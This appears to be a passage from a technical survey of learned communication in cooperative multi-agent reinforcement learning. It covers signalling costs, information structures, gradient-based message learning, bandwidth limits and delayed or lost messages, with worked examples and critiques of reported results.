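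Signalling can also carry a penalty. In the earlier game with two independent bits, where agent 1 tries to match agent 2's bit, suppose agent 2 can first raise a flag that agent 1 sees, but doing so reduces the team's reward by $c$. If agent 2 raises the flag only when its bit is 1, agent 1 can always match the bit and win $r$, so the team earns $r - c/2$ on average. Without the flag it earns 0, so the signal is worthwhile if $c$ is below $2r$.

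A planner that assumes free sharing would never use the flag. Under that assumption, agent 1 knows the bit anyway, so the planner values leaving the flag down at $r$ and raising it at $r - c$. Agents following this plan would earn 0. Oliehoek and colleagues note that such planning treats actions that inform teammates as redundant. It overestimates the value of the whole task and ranks informative actions too low compared with the alternatives.

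Signalling also makes the value harder to define. Suppose agent 2's bit is 1 and it raises the flag. If its policy is to raise the flag only when the bit is 1, the reward is $r - c$. If its policy is to raise the flag whichever bit it has, agent 1 learns nothing and has to guess. The same observations and actions therefore have different values under different policies. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that for separate agents, the optimal value of a joint history and joint action is undefined before the last step unless one specifies the policies followed so far. Computing it exactly requires considering every possible past policy, and their number grows doubly exponentially with the length of the task.

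### Quasi-classical information structures

Liu and colleagues look for problems in which this dependence on past policies disappears. An information structure describes who knows what, and when. It is quasi-classical if, whenever an agent's action can affect what a later agent knows, the later agent also knows everything the earlier agent knew when it acted. In the strict version, the later agent knows the action too. An agent then has no reason to signal through its actions, because everyone who could notice the signal already has the information.

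The flag game is not quasi-classical, because the flag affects what agent 1 sees but agent 1 does not know agent 2's bit. It would be quasi-classical if agent 1 learned the bit when it saw the flag. Sharing everything one step late is always quasi-classical, because an action affects other agents only from the next step on, and by then they know what the acting agent knew. With a two-step delay, an action can affect other agents before they learn the information it was based on. Sharing with delays longer than one step is still quasi-classical if no agent's actions affect the state, as when several sensors track the weather.

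In a learning-to-communicate problem, agents learn both what to send and how to act. Liu and colleagues assume that agents automatically share some information under a fixed rule. At each step, agents can also accept a penalty to share more of their private histories. The information structure under the automatic rule determines whether the problem is quasi-classical. They show that the problem stays hard if even one of four conditions fails.

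| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The automatic sharing is quasi-classical. | PSPACE-hard, even to solve approximately |
| Agents decide what to send using only information that everyone has. | NP-hard |
| Actions that don't affect the state are not part of anyone's later information. | NP-hard |
| The other agents' observations can reflect any change in the state's probabilities. | PSPACE-hard, even to solve approximately |

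The first condition matters even though agents can obtain more information by communicating, because high communication penalties may keep them from obtaining enough. The second rules out signalling through the choice of what to send. If a robot reports only when its bin is full, the others can infer from its silence that the bin isn't full. The third rules out actions whose only use would be as a signal. The last prevents an agent from changing the state in ways that the others can't detect under the automatic rule but that matter once it shares more.

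The pooled observations must also be informative. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are any two probability distributions over states, the observations they produce must differ by at least a fraction $\gamma > 0$ of the difference between them:

$$\|\mathbb{O}^{\top} b_1 - \mathbb{O}^{\top} b_2\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b_1 - b_2\|_1$$

The matrix $\mathbb{O}$ contains the probability of each joint observation in each state. For two simultaneous reports in Dec-Tiger, $\gamma$ is 0.7.

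When all these conditions hold, the problem is much easier. Liu and colleagues treat communicating and acting as separate steps, then add past actions to the shared information where this does not change the best achievable value. The shared information then determines the probabilities of the state and of the agents' private information, regardless of the team's earlier policies. An algorithm can therefore plan backwards from the last step without considering every past policy. It can also discard old shared information with little loss, because informative new observations gradually make the old information irrelevant.

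The method finds a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time for eight patterns of automatic sharing, including one-step delay. Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential. Learning from samples has a similar guarantee. Even a single joint decision by separate agents can be NP-hard, so most of the patterns need further assumptions, such as a reward that is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action.

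The second condition is a serious restriction in practice. Agents may send private observations, but they can't base the decision to send one on how surprising or urgent it is. A robot could report the state of its bin every third step, or whenever the shared record is out of date, but it couldn't report only when the bin is full.

Liu and colleagues also tested how penalising messages affects a team in Dec-Tiger, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1 and information shared automatically after a one-step delay. Over four steps, the teams earned 1.32 without extra sharing and 1.57 when they shared everything immediately without a penalty. With a penalty for each extra item shared, they earned a net 1.54 at a penalty of 0.01, 1.44 at 0.05 and 1.33 at 0.1, where extra communication brought almost no gain.

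## Learned communication: what to send, when, and at what cost

Sharing every observation is best in theory if messages are free, but real channels are limited. In most learned communication, the agents also start with no agreed meaning for their messages, so training has to produce a shared code as well as a policy.

### Learning from the receiver's error

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* why trial and error is a poor way to find a code. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Suppose agent 2 sends its bit to agent 1 in the earlier game with two independent bits. While agent 1 chooses at random, the team earns 0 on average whatever agent 2 sends. The average reward therefore doesn't favour any code for agent 2 to learn, and without a consistent code,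 agent 1 gains nothing by using the messages.

Their first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more action and learns its value by Q-learning, so it faces this problem directly. Their second, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), takes advantage of centralised training. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number $m$ that feeds into the receiver's network, so the two networks form one larger network. Let $\hat m$ be the number that arrives, $\theta$ the sender's parameters and $L = (y - Q_1(h_1, \hat m, a_1))^2$ the receiver's squared temporal-difference error. The chain rule gives

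$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q_1} \cdot \frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial \hat m} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first two factors measure how wrong the receiver's estimate was and how much that estimate depended on the message. The algorithm can therefore adjust the message in the direction that reduces the receiver's error, without trying other messages.

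Suppose a match in the two-bit game earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1. Agent 1 currently values choosing 1 at $0.4(2\hat m - 1)$, and every message is 0.5, so its estimate is always 0. If it chooses 1 and agent 2's bit is 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat m$ is $-2 \times 1 \times 0.8 = -1.6$, so a higher message would have reduced the error. If agent 2's bit is 0, the derivative is $+1.6$. Agent 2 therefore learns to send higher numbers for 1 and lower numbers for 0. If agent 1 ignored messages, the factor of 0.8 would instead be zero and agent 2 would learn nothing, but random initial weights normally make agent 1 slightly sensitive to messages.

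After training, the channel carries only bits, so the sender transmits 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 otherwise. To prepare for this, training adds noise to $m$ and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. With the standard deviation of 2 that Foerster and colleagues found essential, noise flips the sign of an output of 1 about 31% of the time and an output of 6 about 0.1% of the time. The sender therefore learns to output numbers far from zero, which lose little information when converted to bits.

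Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, also pass gradients through messages, but their agents keep sending real numbers after training. In each round of their method, CommNet, agent $j$ combines its own internal vector $h_j$ with the average of the other agents' vectors:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{k \ne j} h_k, \qquad h_j \leftarrow f(h_j, c_j)$$

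Here $J$ is the number of agents. Because the agents average what they receive, the same network works for a team of any size.

In one test of CommNet, five agents were drawn from a pool of 500. Each saw only its own identity number and pulled one of five levers. The reward was the share of levers that at least one agent pulled. CommNet reached 0.94 with reinforcement learning, while the same network trained with messages set to zero reached 0.59. Agents that pull levers at random score 0.67, which is higher than the network without messages, so the comparison exaggerates how much the messages added.

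In a second test, up to ten cars crossed a junction, each seeing only the adjacent squares. With the best type of network, messages reduced the share of runs with a collision from 9.4% to 1.6%. Discrete symbols learned by trial and error reduced it only to 8.4%. The benefit grew as the cars' vision shrank, and cars that saw nothing still succeeded 90% of the time. On a harder map with four junctions, the failure rate fell only from 26.9% to 22.5%. Most of the message vectors in the junction task were close to zero, which suggests that a team often needs far fewer messages.

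### Sending what affects the receiver's choice

NDQ, short for nearly decomposable Q-functions, lets agents act on their own histories most of the time and send messages only where these help. Tonghan Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (2019). Each agent's utility takes its history and incoming messages as input, and a mixing network combines the utilities. Agent $i$ draws its message to agent $j$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{ij}$, which depends on $i$'s history, and a fixed variance of 1. Training aims to maximise

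$$I(A_j; M_{ij} \mid h_j, M_{-i,j}) - \beta H(M_{ij}).$$

The first term measures how much the message $M_{ij}$ reduces uncertainty about the receiver's action $A_j$, given the receiver's history and the messages from everyone else. The second penalises the entropy of the message, with weight $\beta$. Neither term is easy to compute, so the algorithm works with bounds on them. For each message it adds the following to the usual temporal-difference loss, up to a weight:

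$$\mathrm{CE}\big[p(a_j \mid \mathbf{h}),\, q(a_j \mid h_j, m_j)\big] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\, \|\mu_{ij}\|^2$$

The cross-entropy CE is low if a predictor $q$, given only agent $j$'s history and messages, can predict what $j$ would do given everyone's histories. The last term pulls the means towards zero. A message component whose mean stays near zero is only noise, so the team can stop sending it.

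On StarCraft tasks, NDQ's teams could cut more than 80% of their communication without performing worse. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tasks, which shows how so much communication can be redundant. Ten units called Banelings have to find and destroy a Roach. Their teammate, an Overseer, starts next to the Roach, while the Banelings start elsewhere. The eleven units form 110 pairs of sender and receiver, and the Overseer is the sender in ten of them, so if only the Overseer sends messages, 91% of the pairs can go unused.

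NDQ's formula concerns the receiver's choice of action, although the paper describes its aim as reducing uncertainty in the receiver's action values. When the large bin is worth only 1 point, robot A should empty its own full bin whatever B's bin contains. A report from B would improve A's prediction of the team value but not change A's choice, so the first term is zero and the penalty discourages B from reporting. Even when NDQ works as intended, it can therefore leave an agent with a poor prediction of the team value.

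### Sending what lets every agent reconstruct the state

Bae and colleagues instead aim for every agent to be able to reconstruct the state. In their method, LMAC (LLM-driven multi-agent communication), a language model designs the protocol before the agents train.

1. The language model reads a description of the task and of the numbers in the state and observations. It writes a short program that turns observations into messages, aiming to send only what is essential.
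2. A decoder network learns to reconstruct the state from one agent's history and messages, using 5,000 recorded episodes. It counts a variable as recovered if the squared error is below a threshold. The language model then adds messages about variables that agents often fail to recover.
3. After a second check, the language model adds messages that reduce the differences between agents.

In the Overseer task, the first program broadcast the Roach's position relative to the Overseer, which was of limited use to Banelings that did not know where the Overseer was. The second added the Overseer's position and recent history, and the third added a common reference point and the identities of the units each agent could see.

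The finished program runs without the language model, whose calls cost about $0.23 per design. QMIX then trains the agents, together with an encoder that compresses the messages and learns to reconstruct the state. The program takes all the agents' observations as input, so designers have to check that each sender can compute its own part from its own observations.

The table shows win rates in five-against-five SMACv2 battles, averaged over five runs. MAIC is the best of the other communication methods in two of the three columns.

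| Team | Terran, % | Protoss, % | Zerg, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| QMIX, all observations shared | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| NDQ | 59.2 | 48.0 | 38.8 |
| MAIC | 63.8 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |
| QMIX, state known | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |

Sharing all observations gave much worse results than sharing nothing, so the extra input must have made learning harder. Knowing the state raised win rates by only 3 to 8 points, so these battles leave little room for communication to help. LMAC did slightly better than the teams that knew the state, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead over QMIX may come partly from the encoder's extra training. The reported ablations can't rule this out, because none of them runs LMAC with empty messages.

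The evidence that the messages themselves help is stronger on maps that require communication. LMAC won 96.2% of battles in the Overseer task and 75.2% in a task where three Banelings have to explode at the same moment. Bae and colleagues kept the rest of LMAC but replaced its messages with those of two earlier methods. The win rates fell to 59.0% and 23.5% with messages from SMS, and to 25.2% and 16.6% with messages from TarMAC. All four figures are within 5 points of what SMS and TarMAC achieve by themselves, so most of LMAC's lead over them came from the content of its messages.

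How agents processed the messages also mattered. Averaged over the StarCraft communication tasks, the first program won 68.5% of battles, the second 77.8% and the third 82.9%. Without the part of its training loss that filters out redundant information, the third program won only 66.5%, less than the first.

### Shorter messages

Some architectures use the same internal vector to choose actions and to communicate. If a designer shrinks the message to one number, the policy also has only one number to work with. SLIM, the method in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by using a separate encoder for messages. It first encodes an agent's observation as a vector, which the message encoder then compresses. The policy receives the uncompressed vector and a summary of the messages from teammates.

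To compare methods under equal limits, they define a bandwidth budget $\beta$ by

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team that each agent sends to, $k$ the number of rounds per step and $d$ the number of values in a message. An agent that sends 64 numbers once to everybody uses the same budget as one that sends 64 numbers twice to half the team. The table shows average results over four runs at $\beta = 64$.

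| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey, steps to capture (lower is better) | 24.8 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Easier traffic junction, success % | 31.2 | 85.8 | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99.3 |
| Harder traffic junction, success % | 77.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Navigation, reward | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | did not converge | 0.81 |

When the budget fell from 64 to 1, SLIM performed about as well as before, apart from a minor drop at the junctions, while most of the other methods deteriorated sharply. The separate path may not be the main reason, because TarMAC has one too and held up well only in navigation. TarMAC's messages arrive one step late, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Canesse and colleagues also tuned one of SLIM's training settings for these tasks but mostly kept the published settings for its competitors.

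Agents using SLIM can also store past messages. This helps when the prey stands still, because a square a teammate found empty ten steps ago is still empty. At $\beta = 8$, stored messages shortened the harder hunt from 14.3 steps to 13.1, although results without them varied by about 1.5 steps between runs.

A budget of 1 allows one floating-point number per step, typically 32 bits, which is more than enough to identify a car's square at a junction. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) counts individual bits instead and lets agents learn how precise each message should be. Rounding normally blocks the gradient, because a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded output unchanged. The method, which extends earlier work on differentiable discrete communication learning (DDCL), uses shared random noise to avoid this problem.

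1. The sender computes a number $z$ and adds noise $\varepsilon$ between $-\delta/2$ and $\delta/2$. The receiver generates the same noise from a synchronised random number generator.
2. The sender divides the result by $\delta$, rounds down and transmits the whole number.
3. The receiver takes the midpoint of the corresponding interval and subtracts $\varepsilon$.

With $z = 0.6$, $\delta = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sender transmits 2. The midpoint is 0.625, so the receiver reconstructs 0.525. Over many draws, the reconstruction equals $z$ plus noise that does not depend on $z$. The reconstruction's derivative with respect to $z$ is therefore 1, and the receiver's error passes back to the sender unchanged. Larger whole numbers take more bits to send, so training adds a penalty for each number proportional to $\log_2(2|z|/\delta + 1)$, which is about 2.5 bits in this example.

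In a test on an 8 by 8 grid, a speaker told a listener which of six possible squares was the goal. The speaker learned to shorten common messages, using an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, which came up 51.5% of the time, and 16 bits for the rarest, which came up 0.3% of the time. But the code as a whole was inefficient. It averaged 4.75 bits, while a fixed code for six goals needs only 3 and the theoretical minimum is 1.81. Kapoor and colleagues compare the learned code with a fixed code of 6 bits, which is long enough to name any of the 64 squares, including the 58 that were never goals.

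On harder tasks, adding the method to four existing communication systems reduced bandwidth by a factor of between ten and 100,000, usually with similar or better success rates, though the uncertainty was large in the most complex tasks. It is also unclear how far agents can compress their messages before they fail, because the paper's text reports a 55% success rate for the strongest penalty in the grid test, while a figure caption describes success as still perfect.

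Messages can also be compressed after the agents produce them. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* does this with the discrete cosine transform, a standard technique in signal processing. Teams still learned with heavily compressed messages, but their performance fell.

### Late and lost messages

A message that takes several steps to arrive can be better than nothing and still be out of date. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, give each message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ the score

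$$c_{ij} = V^g_{ij} - \lambda V^c_{ij}.$$

The gain $V^g$ is a critic's value for agent $i$'s action with the message minus its value with a blank message. The delay cost $V^c$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities implied by the critic's values with an up-to-date message and those implied with the late one. Agents learn to predict the score from local information and request a message only if the prediction is positive. Senders also include a forecast of their next few observations, so the message is less out of date when it arrives.

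They also bound the return that an agent loses through delay. Let $\Delta_t$ be the divergence between the agent's action probabilities with a timely message and with the late one. If no reward is larger than $R$ in absolute value, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E} \sum_t \gamma^t \sqrt{\Delta_t / 2}.$$

Like several earlier bounds, this one is loose. If a late message makes an agent choose one of two actions 60% of the time instead of 50%, $\Delta_t$ is about 0.02. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is then about 20, which is the largest possible difference between two returns.

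In the experiments, messages took between one and five steps to arrive. On the Overseer map, the method won 92.2% of battles when delays were mostly short and 73.4% when they were mostly long. The best competitor, TGCNet, won 66.4% and 44.5%, respectively. The forecasts contributed more than any other component tested in a navigation task. In a predator-and-prey task, forecasting as far ahead as the longest delay worked best, because errors built up in longer forecasts.

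*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) tested teams trained with MADDPG on several small tasks, over links that could lose messages. The table shows average rewards in a chase task. In the heavy-loss setting, almost no messages arrived.

| Training | Perfect links | Heavy loss |
|---|---|---|
| With every message delivered | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| With 20% of messages dropped at random | 70.3 | 68.7 |
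| Without messages | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| The paper's own method, CC-MADDPG | 134.7 | 138.0 |

Training with dropped messages protects a team against unreliable links. Matching the message loss in training to that expected during execution can help further. In a navigation task with moderate message loss, this improved CC-MADDPG's reward from −127.6 to −98.0.

The table is little evidence that messages helped at all, because most of these scores have standard deviations between 64 and 90 points. The paper argues that communication is critical because the team trained without messages scored low. But that team scored 71.2 under heavy message loss, almost as much as the communicating team with perfect links. It scored 5.2 with perfect links, probably because the test fed it messages, which it had never encountered in training.

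The fall from 75.9 to 1.5 shows how much the team relied on messages, which is different from how much it gained from them. Suppose the two bits in the earlier game always agree. Agent 1 can then earn $r$ every time, either by copying its own bit or by following agent 2's message. If it has learned to follow the message and a lost message looks like a 0, it earns nothing on average once the link fails, while an agent trained without messages would still earn $r$.

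CC-MADDPG kept its lead when almost no messages arrived during the test, so received messages cannot explain the lead either. The method changes the reward in training to make actions depend more on reliable messages and less on unreliable ones. This seems to have improved the policy in some way that doesn't rely on receiving messages during the test.

### Do messages improve value estimates?

A message can help an agent reconstruct the state, predict the team's future reward or increase that reward, but it may do one of these without the others. In the lever game, the environment had no hidden state to reconstruct, yet messages raised the reward by helping agents choose different levers. In the NDQ example, a report from robot B would improve A's prediction but not the team's reward.

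Nearly all the studies above measured rewards or success rates. Bae and colleagues also measured state reconstruction, and found that it improved along with performance. None of the studies reports whether messages brought agents' value predictions closer to the returns that followed. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 29 publications and found no method that was best for every problem. He calls for standard benchmarks and more tests under realistic conditions.

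Gao and colleagues' gain term comes closest, since it compares value predictions with and without a message. But a higher prediction is not necessarily more accurate, and the difference can be a poor measure of the message's value. Suppose the large bin is worth 6 points, A's small bin is full, and B reports the state of its own bin before following its original rule.

| B's report | A's choice | Predicted value with the report | Predicted value of the same action without it | Gain term | Points added by the report |
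|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Stay | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Empty | Go to the hall | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Without a report, A would always go to the hall, so a report of an empty bin doesn't change what A does. That report still gets the higher score because it is good news.

A team can use its communication channel and still gain nothing from it. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends two criteria from Lowe and colleagues for checking whether agents use the channel. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend on what it observes or intends to do, and positive listening means that messages affect the receiver's behaviour. A team can meet both without benefiting, as when agent 1 follows a message that only repeats agent 1's own bit.

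A direct test would keep the trained policies fixed and fit two predictors of the return to the same episodes. One would receive the real messages and the other would receive messages shuffled between episodes, which look the same but say nothing about the current situation. With enough data, the difference between their mean squared errors would approach

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, m, a_i) - Q_i^{\pi}(h_i, a_i)\big)^2\Big],$$

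which is the part of the variance that the message explains.

The test would also need some randomly chosen actions. In the game with independent bits, an agent that always follows a correct message earns $r$ every time, so a predictor can forecast the return perfectly without any messages. If agent 1 chooses at random, the return is $r$ or $-r$, and only a predictor that receives the message can forecast which. Lower prediction error in a team that communicates does not by itself show that its agents are better informed, because messages can also make the team's returns less variable.
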